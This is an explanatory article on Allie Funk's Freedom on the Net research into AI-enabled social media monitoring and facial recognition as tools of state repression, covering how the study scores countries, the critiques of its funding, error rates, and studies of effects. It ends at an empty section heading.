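# Allie Funk on AI-enabled surveillance, facial recognition and spyware as tools of repression

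## Allie Funk's work and how Freedom on the Net measures surveillance

Allie Funk is a researcher on technology and human rights. Until 2025 she led the technology and democracy work of Freedom House, a US nonprofit founded in 1941 that promotes democracy and human rights. There she oversaw *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study of human rights online that scores each country from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more freedom. Each edition assesses the twelve months from June to May, which Freedom House calls the coverage period. Much of the study concerns digital repression, which is a state's use of digital technology to watch, silence or punish people for speech, belief or association. The editions that Funk co-wrote discuss at length how states watch people through automated monitoring of social media, facial recognition and commercial spyware, which is software that private firms sell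 to governments for secretly entering a person's phone or computer.

### Career and authorship

Funk worked on surveillance before she joined Freedom House. Her Freedom House staff profile, *Allie Funk*, lists earlier work at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers on reforming US surveillance practices, closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility and protecting the right to counsel. It also lists work with the foreign policy team at Human Rights First. In July 2019 she described in WIRED how hard it was to opt out of facial recognition at an airport, and in January 2020 she wrote there about social media surveillance at the border. She and Steven Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression, wrote a 2023 Lawfare article on President Biden's spyware order.

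Funk co-wrote the main essay of each edition of *Freedom on the Net* from 2019 to 2024. She wrote the essays for 2019 (*The Crisis of Social Media*), 2020 (*The Pandemic's Digital Shadow*) and 2021 (*The Global Drive to Control Big Tech*) with Adrian Shahbaz, later Freedom House's vice president for research. Kian Vesteinsson joined them for 2022 (*Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet*) and 2023, when Funk was first listed as lead author. Funk, Vesteinsson and Grant Baker wrote the 2024 essay, *The Struggle for Trust Online*.

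Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) still name Funk as research director and list her fourth among the six editors of the 2025 edition. The edition's essay credits only Vesteinsson and Baker, so its argument is theirs rather than hers. Vesteinsson alone wrote the 2026 essay, after Funk had left.

### How an edition is made

For the editions Funk co-wrote, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* says that staff invited at least one outside researcher or organisation per country to write a full narrative report, and trained them in the method. These contributors submitted draft scores with their reports, then attended a regional ratings review meeting, where participants critiqued the drafts and adjusted them using written coding guidelines. Finally, staff edited the reports and reviewed all the scores again to keep them comparable across countries.

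More than 85 researchers covered 70 countries for *Freedom on the Net* in 2023, and more than 95 covered 72 countries in 2024, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023) and *Acknowledgements* (2024). The researchers for 19 countries in 2023 and 25 in 2024 were anonymous for their own safety, including those for China and Russia in both years. This precaution is plainly needed, but it means outside readers cannot assess the researchers who scored some of the countries where surveillance matters most.

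A country's score is the sum of points on 21 questions in three groups. Obstacles to access (5 questions, 25 points) covers infrastructure, prices and shutdowns. Limits on content (8 questions, 35 points) covers blocking, deletion, manipulation and self-censorship. Violations of user rights (8 questions, 40 points) covers laws, arrests, violence, hacking and surveillance. A total of 70 or more makes a country Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and anything lower Not Free. Before 2019, higher scores meant less freedom, so anyone comparing Funk's editions with older ones has to invert the older scores first.

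Three questions in the user rights group deal with surveillance directly.

| Question | Points | What researchers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and encryption | 0–4 | Real-name registration, bans on encryption tools, laws that weaken encryption |
| State surveillance of internet activities | 0–6 | Bulk collection, monitoring of public posts, spyware and extraction technology, use of AI without proper oversight, searches of devices |
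| Data collection by companies | 0–6 | Data protection law (biometric data included), government access without legal process, purchases of data, compulsory local storage |

Together they carry 16 of the 100 points. A further question, on self-censorship, asks among other things whether fear of surveillance keeps people quiet.

Readers who want to learn about individual surveillance technologies have to go to the country reports and main essays, because the scores do not separate them. Spyware, automated monitoring of social media and manual searches of detainees' phones all count toward one question worth six points. A government that adds spyware to an already intrusive system may lose one point or none, and readers cannot tell from the published total which tool lowered the score. Facial recognition has no question of its own. It is covered under the items on biometric data and on AI,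 and the main question concerns surveillance of *internet activities*, which does not describe street cameras well.

### What a count of countries can tell

The best-known numbers also come from the essays, and they are tallies of countries rather than scores. In 2019, for example, Shahbaz and Funk reported that at least 40 of 65 countries had advanced social media surveillance programmes. A country counts once if researchers found public evidence of the practice. For the 2023 essay, Freedom House first identified several ways in which AI worsened digital repression, then gathered information on them across all 70 countries from the country reports, its own research and outside sources such as the AI Incident Database.

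A count like this measures how many governments have adopted a practice, not how many people they watched or what happened to those people afterwards. A country adds one to the total whether it runs a trial in one police force or a nationwide system, and whether it has one million people or one billion. The words "at least" are also literal, because the count misses any programme that left no trace in procurement records, leaks or news reports. Such programmes are probably most common where the press is weakest.

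Freedom House sometimes weights its tallies by population, and the resulting figures can be misread in another way. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) estimates that 81 percent of internet users live in countries where individuals were arrested or imprisoned over posts on political, social or religious issues. That figure includes every internet user in those countries, and the share who were arrested is tiny by comparison.

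The counts from different editions also do not form a consistent time series. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023), in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people faced legal repercussions for expressing themselves online in a record 55 of 70 countries. The 2025 edition reported a new record of 57 of 72. The share rose only from 78.6 to 79.2 percent, so nearly the whole increase in the count could come from the two extra countries. The definitions also differ, because the later count covers countries with arrests or imprisonment, while "legal repercussions" appears to include fines and lawsuits as well. The surveillance counts are even easier to misread, because the 2021 finding about spyware and data-extraction tools in 45 of 70 countries looks like an update of the earlier 40 of 65 but counts different technology.

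Counts from the latest edition cannot be compared directly with those from earlier ones. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) covers 38 countries, after Freedom House paused its coverage of 34. That change alone would cut any tally by about half, even if nothing in the world had changed. Percentages are not comparable either, because Freedom House chose the 38 to give a range of regions, regime types and internet controls, and they may not resemble the full 72. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) records the launch event, where Vesteinsson said the 38 countries have about 71 percent of the world's internet users; the year before, the report covered 89 percent.

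Following one country's score from year to year is safer, but Freedom House changed how it produced the report in 2025 "because of budget constraints." Its own staff researched all 72 countries and reviewed the scores, consulting independent experts on the scores of a majority of them. Staff also wrote short summaries to replace the full reports by country authors, and consulted outside experts on only some of these summaries. A one-point difference between a country's 2025 score and its earlier ones may therefore reflect a change in the country or a change in who judged it.

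### Money and critics

The budget constraints came from cuts in US government funding. Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018), for the edition before Funk's first, lists the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor among the donors, and the bureau appears again in 2023 and 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *Internet freedom declines in US, Germany* (2025) describes Freedom House as historically funded in large part by the US government but operating independently. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze foreign assistance, and on March 4 it terminated the multiyear grant that had supported *Freedom on the Net*. Iyer and Hendrix's *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) quotes a Freedom House statement that the freeze ultimately ended more than 80 percent of the organisation's programmes and activities. Freedom House laid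 off a large part of its staff and ended its longstanding contracts with the study's researchers.

The 2025 edition went ahead with other funding, from the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, the Internet Society and its foundation, the New York Community Trust and the privacy company Proton. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in 2026 Freedom House still could not work with researchers and local organisations in every country, as it once had, and relied on summaries by staff.

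Critics had raised concerns about Freedom House's government funding long before it ran out. They usually target *Freedom in the World*, its older report on political rights and civil liberties, which also relies on expert scoring. In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices*, Steiner tested whether Freedom House favors US allies. If it rates them higher than other democracy indices would predict, something other than democracy is probably affecting the ratings. He found a substantial bias before 1988 and weaker signs of one afterwards. His later data mostly stop at 2000, and he urges great caution in extending the result to recent ratings.

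Royce (2026) goes much further in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*. Writing in a Russian journal, he argues that Freedom House is essentially part of the US government and political establishment, so its judgments are liable to follow Washington's attitude to the state being rated. From the American right, the Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It examines reports on the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland and finds a steady bias against mainstream conservative parties, because Freedom House treats disputed policy questions such as immigration as matters of human rights. Both criticisms could be right, since an organisation could lean towards Washington in its foreign judgments and towards progressives in its domestic ones.

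Freedom House defends its method by saying that it develops the questions with international experts and grounds them in human rights standards, above all Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also points to its coding guidelines and rounds of review. It states that "our donors have no influence over the content of our publications," and adds that private US donations pay for all its research on the United States. This responds to the charge of interference but does not address the concern that staff, reviewers and funders may share an outlook, which no rule about donors could remove. The regional review meetings gave some protection against that, but they ended when the old process did. Corporate donors raise a similar concern on a smaller scale, because Amazon, Google and Verizon supported the 2023 edition and one of the 21 questions covers data collection by technology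 companies.

For surveillance, these objections apply more to the scores than to the reported facts. Deciding whether a country deserves two points or three for state surveillance takes judgment, but readers can check whether a police force bought a particular system, since Freedom House makes the data and sources behind its essays available. Researchers' choices about where to look could still introduce bias. Funk's own articles suggest that she was willing to criticize her own government. Besides the airport and border pieces, she wrote in 2019 that new US visa requirements threatened privacy and free expression.

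### The argument of the 2023 edition

Funk comes closest to a general thesis in her 2023 essay with Shahbaz and Vesteinsson. The essay is about artificial intelligence, in particular machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. Funk and her colleagues call AI "an amplifier of digital repression". Governments already censored, spied and spread falsehoods, and AI lets them do so faster, more cheaply and more effectively. Software can search social media for signs of dissent, or match face scans against huge datasets to identify protesters, at a scale and speed that human officers could not manage.

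Freedom on the Net argues that AI amplifies existing methods of repression without replacing them. It found laws in at least 21 countries that require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech, and political uses of generative AI in at least 16. Older methods also remained common that year, when a record 41 governments blocked websites and at least 47 used human commentators to manipulate online discussion. In Myanmar, the army and its informants shared information on dissidents through groups on the messaging app Telegram, which was enough to get people detained and in some cases forcibly disappeared. The counts show that governments have adopted AI, but they don't measure how much governments save by using it. The claim that AI makes repression cheaper rests on reasoning about labour, though that reasoning is hard to fault.

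Funk and her co-authors also argue that the existential risks of future AI, which many observers have debated, "should not be allowed to overshadow" the damage that AI is doing to internet freedom now. They do not say that the future risks are unreal or small. Their argument is about priority, so it has force only to the extent that the two concerns compete for legislators' time. They wanted democratic governments to adopt regulation grounded in human rights, transparency and accountability that would bind states as well as companies, because they believed that relying too much on companies to regulate themselves had already left people exposed.

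## Automated monitoring of social media

Governments were reading their citizens' posts long before software could do it for them. Iranian authorities have boasted of 42,000 volunteers who watch online speech, and China's Communist Party has recruited thousands of people to search the internet and report what they find. *Social Media Surveillance* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2019), a chapter in the first edition that Funk co-wrote, describes how governments came to automate much of this work. Social media surveillance is the collection and analysis of personal data from online platforms, often automated and covering many people at once.

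### How the monitoring works

Monitoring software first collects posts and their metadata, such as who sent each post, when and to whom. Users who write nothing still leave a record of their contacts, likes and group memberships.

Link analysis maps the relationships in these records. Each account is a point and each friendship, reply or shared group is a line, so an analyst can start from one known activist and find everyone within two steps. A connection alone can be enough to draw police attention. According to reports from March 2019, Chinese authorities detained and interrogated a member of the Uighur Muslim minority for three days because someone on that person's WeChat contact list had "checked in" from Mecca.

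The software also uses natural-language processing to interpret each post and sentiment analysis to assign it an attitude, such as approval or hostility. These tools typically learn from examples that people have labelled, so what counts as "hostile to the government" depends on the labellers' judgement. Other components infer where a user has been, is now or will probably go next.

Finally, the system flags posts or people to officials, who decide whether to investigate, question or arrest anyone. A security researcher found an unsecured Chinese database containing the profiles, messages and shared files of about 364 million users. It was updated daily for police to follow up manually. Machine learning can also identify possible patterns that officials had not thought to look for, so a person may come under suspicion before anyone has defined the offence.

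Shahbaz and Funk call automated monitoring broader than spyware because it can cover everyone on a platform, while spyware enters the devices of chosen individuals. They also say it is no less invasive. Billions of people use these platforms to talk to family and friends and to express political and religious beliefs, and software can infer things that a user never posted. The claim about invasiveness is doubtful for any one person, since spyware can open private messages and switch on a microphone. It is more convincing for a whole society, because spyware reaches few people and monitoring can reach most.

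### Programmes in 40 countries, arrests in 47

Shahbaz and Funk found advanced social media monitoring programmes in at least 40 of 65 countries. Fifteen of the 40 had started or expanded a programme in the previous year. In Asia, 13 of 15 countries had a programme in use or under development.

In the same edition, a record 47 countries arrested users for political, social or religious speech. At least 22 countries must have had both monitoring and arrests, because 40 and 47 add up to 22 more than 65, but this overlap does not show that monitoring caused the arrests. Shahbaz and Funk did not trace the arrests back to software, and one of their own cases is evidence against that explanation. Vietnam sentenced the environmentalist Lê Đình Lượng to 20 years in prison, partly over Facebook posts, weeks before it announced a unit that would analyse millions of posts by machine. Police can usually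 find a well-known activist's public posts without such software. Shahbaz and Funk's prediction that blanket monitoring would lead to more arrests is still plausible.

### What it costs

According to reports from December 2018, Kazakhstan had bought a $4.3 million automated tool to track signs of political discontent on social media. Screenshots showed that it used deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks, to "detect materials that discredit the state." The supplier had links to Russia's Federal Security Service, and the US Treasury had sanctioned it for its activities around the 2016 US elections. Kazakh courts had already imposed multiyear sentences for posts they deemed supportive of a banned opposition party, Democratic Choice of Kazakhstan, so the software could search for roughly the kind of speech that the courts punished. Shahbaz and Funk say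 only that such tools would be easy to abuse there, and they cite no arrest that began with software flagging a post.

Semptian, a Chinese firm, asked $1.5 million to $2.5 million to monitor the online activities of five million people, or 30 to 50 cents each. Kazakhstan's purchase cost about 24 cents for each of its roughly 18 million residents. (Semptian also claimed to be monitoring over 200 million people in China, but that figure is the company's own.) Shahbaz and Funk don't give comparable costs for human readers or for the officers who act on the flags. Still, the prices lend some support to the later claim by Funk and her colleagues that AI makes repression cheaper, since most governments could afford 50 cents per person.

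Democracies helped spread these skills. In September 2018, US Army personnel trained Philippine officials for a new monitoring unit. In April 2019, Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, a force notorious for extrajudicial killings and torture, had approval to travel to the United States for training on location-based monitoring software.

### Monitoring in democracies

Many of the tools used in democracies came from battlefields and counterterrorism, and Shahbaz and Funk object that agencies now use them to monitor ordinary politics. Police in London reportedly monitored almost 9,000 campaigners of the left, right and centre, many of whom had no criminal background. They applied location tracking and sentiment analysis to data scraped from Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, then compiled a secret dossier on each person.

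Documents leaked in March 2019 showed that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had listed 59 people for closer checks at the Mexican border. The list included both Americans and foreigners, among them journalists, lawyers, immigration activists and people who ran Facebook groups. Arrests followed in nine cases. Keeping such a short list does not require artificial intelligence, so the case is better evidence of what an agency may do with information about activists than of what automation adds. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2019* (2019) recorded a third straight year of decline for the United States and described officials increasingly monitoring social media to learn about peaceful protests and critical reporting.

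In June 2019 the State Department began asking visa applicants for social media information and for all the email addresses and phone numbers they had used in the previous five years. The change could affect up to 15 million people, according to Mintz's *Decreased Privacy in the Visa Application Process* (2019). Funk, writing under her own name in The Hill, argued in *New US visa requirements threaten privacy and freedom of expression* that applicants would censor themselves because nobody had told them which posts might count against them. She also warned that the border agency could pass the data to other agencies and even foreign states, and that less free governments would cite the American rule to justify their own. Singapore had recently pointed to a German law on online content when it drafted its law on falsehoods. Funk wanted the State Department to revoke the policy.

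On January 9, 2020, WIRED published Funk's article *Iran Tensions Increase Social Media Surveillance at the Border*. Days earlier, media outlets had reported that more than 60 people of Iranian descent, including US citizens, had been stuck at the crossing between Canada and Washington state. The digital rights group EFF (2020) said that at least one case involved a traveller's phone and pointed out that CBP's policy prohibits searches of cloud content.

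### US immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The US government has since gone well beyond the rule that Funk opposed. In March 2025 State Department officials revealed "Catch and Revoke", a programme that uses AI to scan social media and revoke the visas of foreigners "who appear to support Hamas or other designated terror groups." Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance*, a 2025 article first published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses the programme alongside government plans to gather the social media identifiers of more than 33 million people. Freedom House does not list the article among Funk's selected publications, so its arguments are best credited to the organisation and not to her. In the three months after President Trump ordered stricter vetting, more than 1,500 students lost their immigration status or had it abruptly altered,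 though nobody outside the government knows how many of these cases began with software. The government later restored many students' status when faced with court challenges.

The United States has expanded its social media screening of visa applicants in steps. Consular officers began a full review of the online presence of student and exchange applicants after guidance of June 18, 2025, summarised in the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a record of US policy changes, lists an extension in March 2026 to fiancés, religious workers and victims of trafficking and other crimes, among others. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added foreign journalists from October 1. The department now instructs applicants, who already had to identify their accounts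 in 2019, to set all their profiles to "public" or "open". CBP has also proposed to require visitors from 42 countries who need no visa to provide five years of social media history, according to the law firm Littler.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has meanwhile sought to monitor its critics, including citizens. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) described its request for contractors to watch social media around the clock. A year later, the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that ICE wanted to follow "all social media activities" in real time and receive daily reports of "negative references to ICE", according to Wilkins (2026) in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds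 ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors may build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages.

ICE says its purpose is to find threats that could disrupt its lawful work, but Wilkins calls this a pretext. Some posts may well threaten officers, but a daily report of negative references would contain far more criticism than threats. The government has also tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union counts dozens of grand jury subpoenas aimed at identifying critics. In August, the Wall Street Journal found that prosecutors had filed no charges in the grand jury cases it examined, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

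### What errors do, and what remains when they fall

In 2019, Shahbaz and Funk objected to such systems partly on technical grounds. They cited research that found language tools to be 70 to 80 percent accurate, and warned that software was especially likely to misread slang and languages other than English. At that accuracy, most flags are wrong when real threats are rare. Suppose an agency scans one million posts, of which 1,000 contain real threats, and its tool correctly classifies 80 percent of the threats and 80 percent of the harmless posts. It would flag 800 threats, but also a fifth of the 999,000 harmless posts, or 199,800, so only about one flag in 250 would be right.

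| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Threats flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |

Even at 99 percent accuracy, ten of every eleven flags are on harmless posts. If errors fell at random, someone who wrote 100 harmless posts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice errors cluster, so the chance would be higher for speakers of a dialect that the software handles badly and lower for most others.

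The 70 to 80 percent figure is no longer a sound basis for criticising current systems, because it describes software from before today's large language models, which are far better at slang, context and languages other than English. But a model's general ability does not show how often an agency's system makes mistakes. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes the AI used in US immigration enforcement as "largely untested, undisclosed, and unreviewed."

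Even with better models, reasonable people will disagree about whether a given post "appears to support" a terrorist group, so a system can match its labels perfectly and still reproduce one official's politics. Such a system is also much more reliable for finding critics than for finding attackers, because criticism is more common. If 100,000 of the million posts in the example above are critical, a tool with 99 percent accuracy flags 99,000 of them and 9,000 others, so more than nine in ten flags are correct.

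### The chilling effect

Shahbaz and Funk also argued that monitoring is harmful even when it makes no errors. People who expect officials to read their posts say less and become warier of joining groups or organising protests. Journalists and activists may drop criticism they would otherwise have published. Greater accuracy can make this worse, because critics have less hope of going unnoticed.

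Evidence that monitoring leads people to censor themselves comes largely from people with a stake in the matter. Kilmurry (2019), in *A New U.S. Visa Requirement Is Silencing Foreign Filmmakers*, wrote that documentary makers had little choice but to censor themselves if they wanted to present their films in the United States. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that republished his article, was suing over the visa rule at the time. That suit ended with an opinion in June 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio*. In October 2025 three labour unions sued over the monitoring of noncitizens' speech, and EFF, which represents them, says the programme has frightened citizens into silence too. Self-censorship is hard to count because the missing posts leave no trace. Still, the mechanism needs little proof when ICE itself tells users in a document that they can opt out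 of monitoring by not posting, as Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*.

A narrow system could in principle chill less speech as it became more accurate. If it rarely erred and people trusted it to flag only threats of violence, harmless users would have little to fear. That trust depends on published rules and a way to check that officials follow them.

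### The security case and the limits proposed

Governments have serious reasons to monitor public posts. Some attackers announce their plans, and an agency that ignored an open threat would rightly be blamed. Software also makes the job manageable. In the example above, the 99 percent accurate tool leaves officers with 10,980 posts to read instead of a million, and it misses only ten threats. False flags do limited harm if a person reads each flagged post and discards the mistakes. The State Department says that officers must establish whether each visa applicant poses a threat, and that a visa is a privilege. Freedom House itself accepts that surveillance can protect national security and help fight crime when governments use it responsibly.

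Shahbaz and Funk answered that there was little if any public evidence that the technology worked better than less invasive methods. Secrecy may explain part of this lack of evidence, because agencies seldom disclose the plots they stop. It also means the public has to take the benefits on trust, and innocent people can be put on watch lists without knowing it, so they cannot contest the mistake.

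The two authors asked for safeguards rather than a complete ban. They wanted agencies to be open about their programmes, consult the communities affected, publish civil rights assessments, and be held accountable for misuse, with remedies for the victims. They also wanted legislators to update privacy law. Their firmest limit was that governments should not proactively monitor the planning of peaceful protests or people's involvement in nonviolent political groups. ICE's daily reports on its critics would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

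Funk told Coda Story in 2019 that governments should get personal data only in limited circumstances set by law, with a judge's authorisation and a time limit. Such a rule would cover demands for private messages or an account holder's name. It fits public posts less well, because police generally need no warrant to read what anyone can read. In the United States, the dispute over monitoring public posts has therefore gone to court as a free speech case. A federal judge refused to dismiss the unions' lawsuit in October 2026, according to *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026), but the court has yet to decide whether the monitoring is lawful.

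## Facial recognition and other biometric surveillance

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to verify a person's identity or find them. It is one form of biometric surveillance, which identifies people by physical traits such as their faces, fingerprints, irises and DNA. It is much harder to cross a city or board a plane without showing one's face than to stay off social media.

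### How a face becomes a match

The software first detects a face in the image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people do not. In current systems, the individual numbers do not correspond to simple measurements like the distance between the eyes, although popular explanations, such as The Markup's *Can I Opt Out of Facial Scans at the Airport?* (2020), describe such measurements.

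The software compares two templates by computing a similarity score, such as the cosine of the angle between them, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator wants to find.

Verification compares one face with one record. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, told reporters that it wanted to help officers determine that passengers are who they say they are, according to Fortune (2023). Identification compares one face with many records, so errors add up. Suppose photographs of two different people match once in a million comparisons. A passport check makes one comparison, so it will almost never confuse two strangers. A camera with a watchlist of 10,000 people makes 10,000 comparisons for each passer-by, so about 1 percent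 of people who are not on the list will set off an alert. A station with 50,000 passengers a day would have about 500 false alerts daily.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known official test. By 2025 the leading algorithms in that test missed roughly one person in a thousand when searching mugshots of 12 million people, at a threshold that allowed three false alarms per thousand searches for people who were not in the database. Accuracy is lower on street images. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software that London's police use on crowds. At the recommended setting, the software found 89 percent of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000. In the station above, that would mean about eight false alerts a day.

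These averages combine groups with different error rates. NIST evaluated 189 algorithms in 2019 and found 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### Funk at the airport

In 2019 Funk was about to board a Delta flight to Tokyo when staff told passengers to put their passports away because the gate was scanning faces. She did not recall hearing anyone mention that passengers could decline. She left the line to ask at an information desk how to opt out, then queued again and requested a passport scan at the gate. She told The Markup that the scan itself took "maybe another couple seconds".

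Funk concluded in WIRED that the right to opt out of face scans meant little when nobody explained it. Federal agencies and airlines called the scans optional but steered travellers towards the camera by keeping quiet about the alternative. She reported Delta's figure that only 2 percent of customers opted out, which is weak evidence of consent if most of the others did not know they could.

Funk's own refusal went smoothly once she knew what to ask for. In January 2020, Delta staff in New York told Varoon Mathur, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, that he could not board without a scan, and he gave in after about 15 minutes. Later accounts suggest that the problem persisted. Many travellers surveyed for the Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* experienced the scans as mandatory. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes signs that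 mention "biometric identity technology" without plainly saying "facial recognition". Travellers could still decline TSA's scans in April 2026, but a rule in force since December 2025 lets officers require photographs of all noncitizens entering or leaving the country.

The government learns little new about a passenger from a scan at the gate, because the airline has already sent US Customs and Border Protection the passenger list, and the agency has pulled the matching passport photographs into a gallery for the flight. In 2020 the agency said it deleted citizens' new photographs within 12 hours of a match, although it kept records of their travel for 15 years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, raises a more serious objection in *Yes, You Can Opt Out of TSA Facial Recognition* (2026), arguing that the programme "normalizes the use of our face as our ID".

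### The pandemic prediction

In *False Panacea*, Shahbaz and Funk (2020) predicted that surveillance introduced against COVID-19 would outlast the disease. Their precedent was the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when governments gave security agencies powers that became permanent. They expected the new health surveillance systems to be "remarkably difficult, if not impossible, to decommission", because agencies would always ask for more data and insurers, marketers and other businesses would want it too.

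The essay's best-known figure is about phones. At least 54 of 65 countries had apps for tracing contacts or enforcing quarantine. Some of these apps asked for selfies, and Moscow's fined the wrong identical twin, but the figure does not count countries that used facial recognition. For that, Shahbaz and Funk gave individual cases:

- Moscow reportedly used a network of more than 100,000 cameras with facial recognition to enforce quarantines in March 2020.
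- Chinese authorities added thermal detection to facial recognition cameras in 10 cities, and the company Hanwang said it could identify people wearing masks.
- Bangkok piloted a German border-control system meant to match faces and detect fever at the same time.
- India was building a nationwide facial recognition programme, though the essay did not present it as a response to the virus.

They also objected that the technology was inaccurate, citing 99 percent accuracy for white men and error rates of up to 35 percent for women with darker skin. Those numbers match *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested whether software could tell a person's gender from a photograph. That differs from identifying the person, so NIST's results are better evidence of bias in identification.

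The prediction has held only in part. Many governments shut down their tracing apps, and China dropped most of its controls in December 2022. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this a "swift rollback". These systems were therefore easier to dismantle than Shahbaz and Funk had feared. But their warning about misuse proved correct earlier that year, when officials in Henan province turned bank depositors' health codes red to keep them from protesting.

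Cameras have outlasted pandemic apps, but they were often installed for other reasons. Moscow's police were already using theirs against protesters in 2019. The pandemic more clearly helped make face scans respectable. Peterson (2020) argued in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* that public health had legitimised China's tools, including recognition of people in masks. Delta cited the pandemic when it announced plans to extend facial recognition from Detroit across its network.

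Governments have since also turned to age checks to protect children online, and some of these checks use images of people's faces. In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson found that 10 of 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other nonpornographic content. One method estimates age from signs such as wrinkles and facial hair. It need not compare the face with a stored one, so it is not facial recognition. Platforms that check identity documents often ask for a face photo to verify the holder. Vesteinsson warned that age estimates are often wrong for older teenagers and young adults, and that collecting such images creates new risks. A breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed 70,000 photographs of government IDs.

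### From camera to arrest

To identify protesters from camera footage, police need the "massive datasets" that Funk and colleagues described in the 2023 edition. They match the faces to passports, driving licences or police files that the state already holds. One Chinese police contract from 2018 required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. Police monitoring the internet found photographs of Glukhin on Telegram, obtained footage from metro cameras and identified him. Officers stopped him in the metro a week after the ride. Glukhin said they told him that facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

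In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Russia did not admit to using facial recognition, but the judges inferred it from how quickly he was identified and the lack of any other explanation. The case illustrates how hard it is for a defendant to prove what the software did. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes Sfera, the Moscow metro's system for paying by face, which police have reportedly used to identify people who joined earlier antigovernment protests.

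### Does it reduce unrest?

Glukhin's case shows that police can find one protester, but not that facial recognition reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether it does in China by combining 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government procurement records, including facial recognition firms' contracts with police and other security agencies.

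The economists first asked whether unrest led to purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor could drive both, so the economists also made an estimate using only the unrest that local weather helped to explain. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

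Measuring the effect on later unrest was harder because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so Beraja and colleagues compared how unrest in different prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one standard deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of police AI reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

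This is the best evidence that the technology helps an authoritarian state keep control, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not random, so some other feature of heavily equipped police forces could still explain part of the result. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were classed as demands or threats. The contracts do not show whether police arrested people or frightened them into staying at home. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI.

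Nationwide protests against lockdowns broke out in November 2022, after years of such purchases. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI can replace some police officers but cannot make a huge population predictable. This argument is compatible with the economists' result, since a tool that reduces local unrest may still fail when people across the country share a grievance.

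Later research on exports found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Imports during unrest also coincided with less fair elections, but this might be because governments that are already becoming more repressive both buy cameras and rig votes.

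### The police case and the reply

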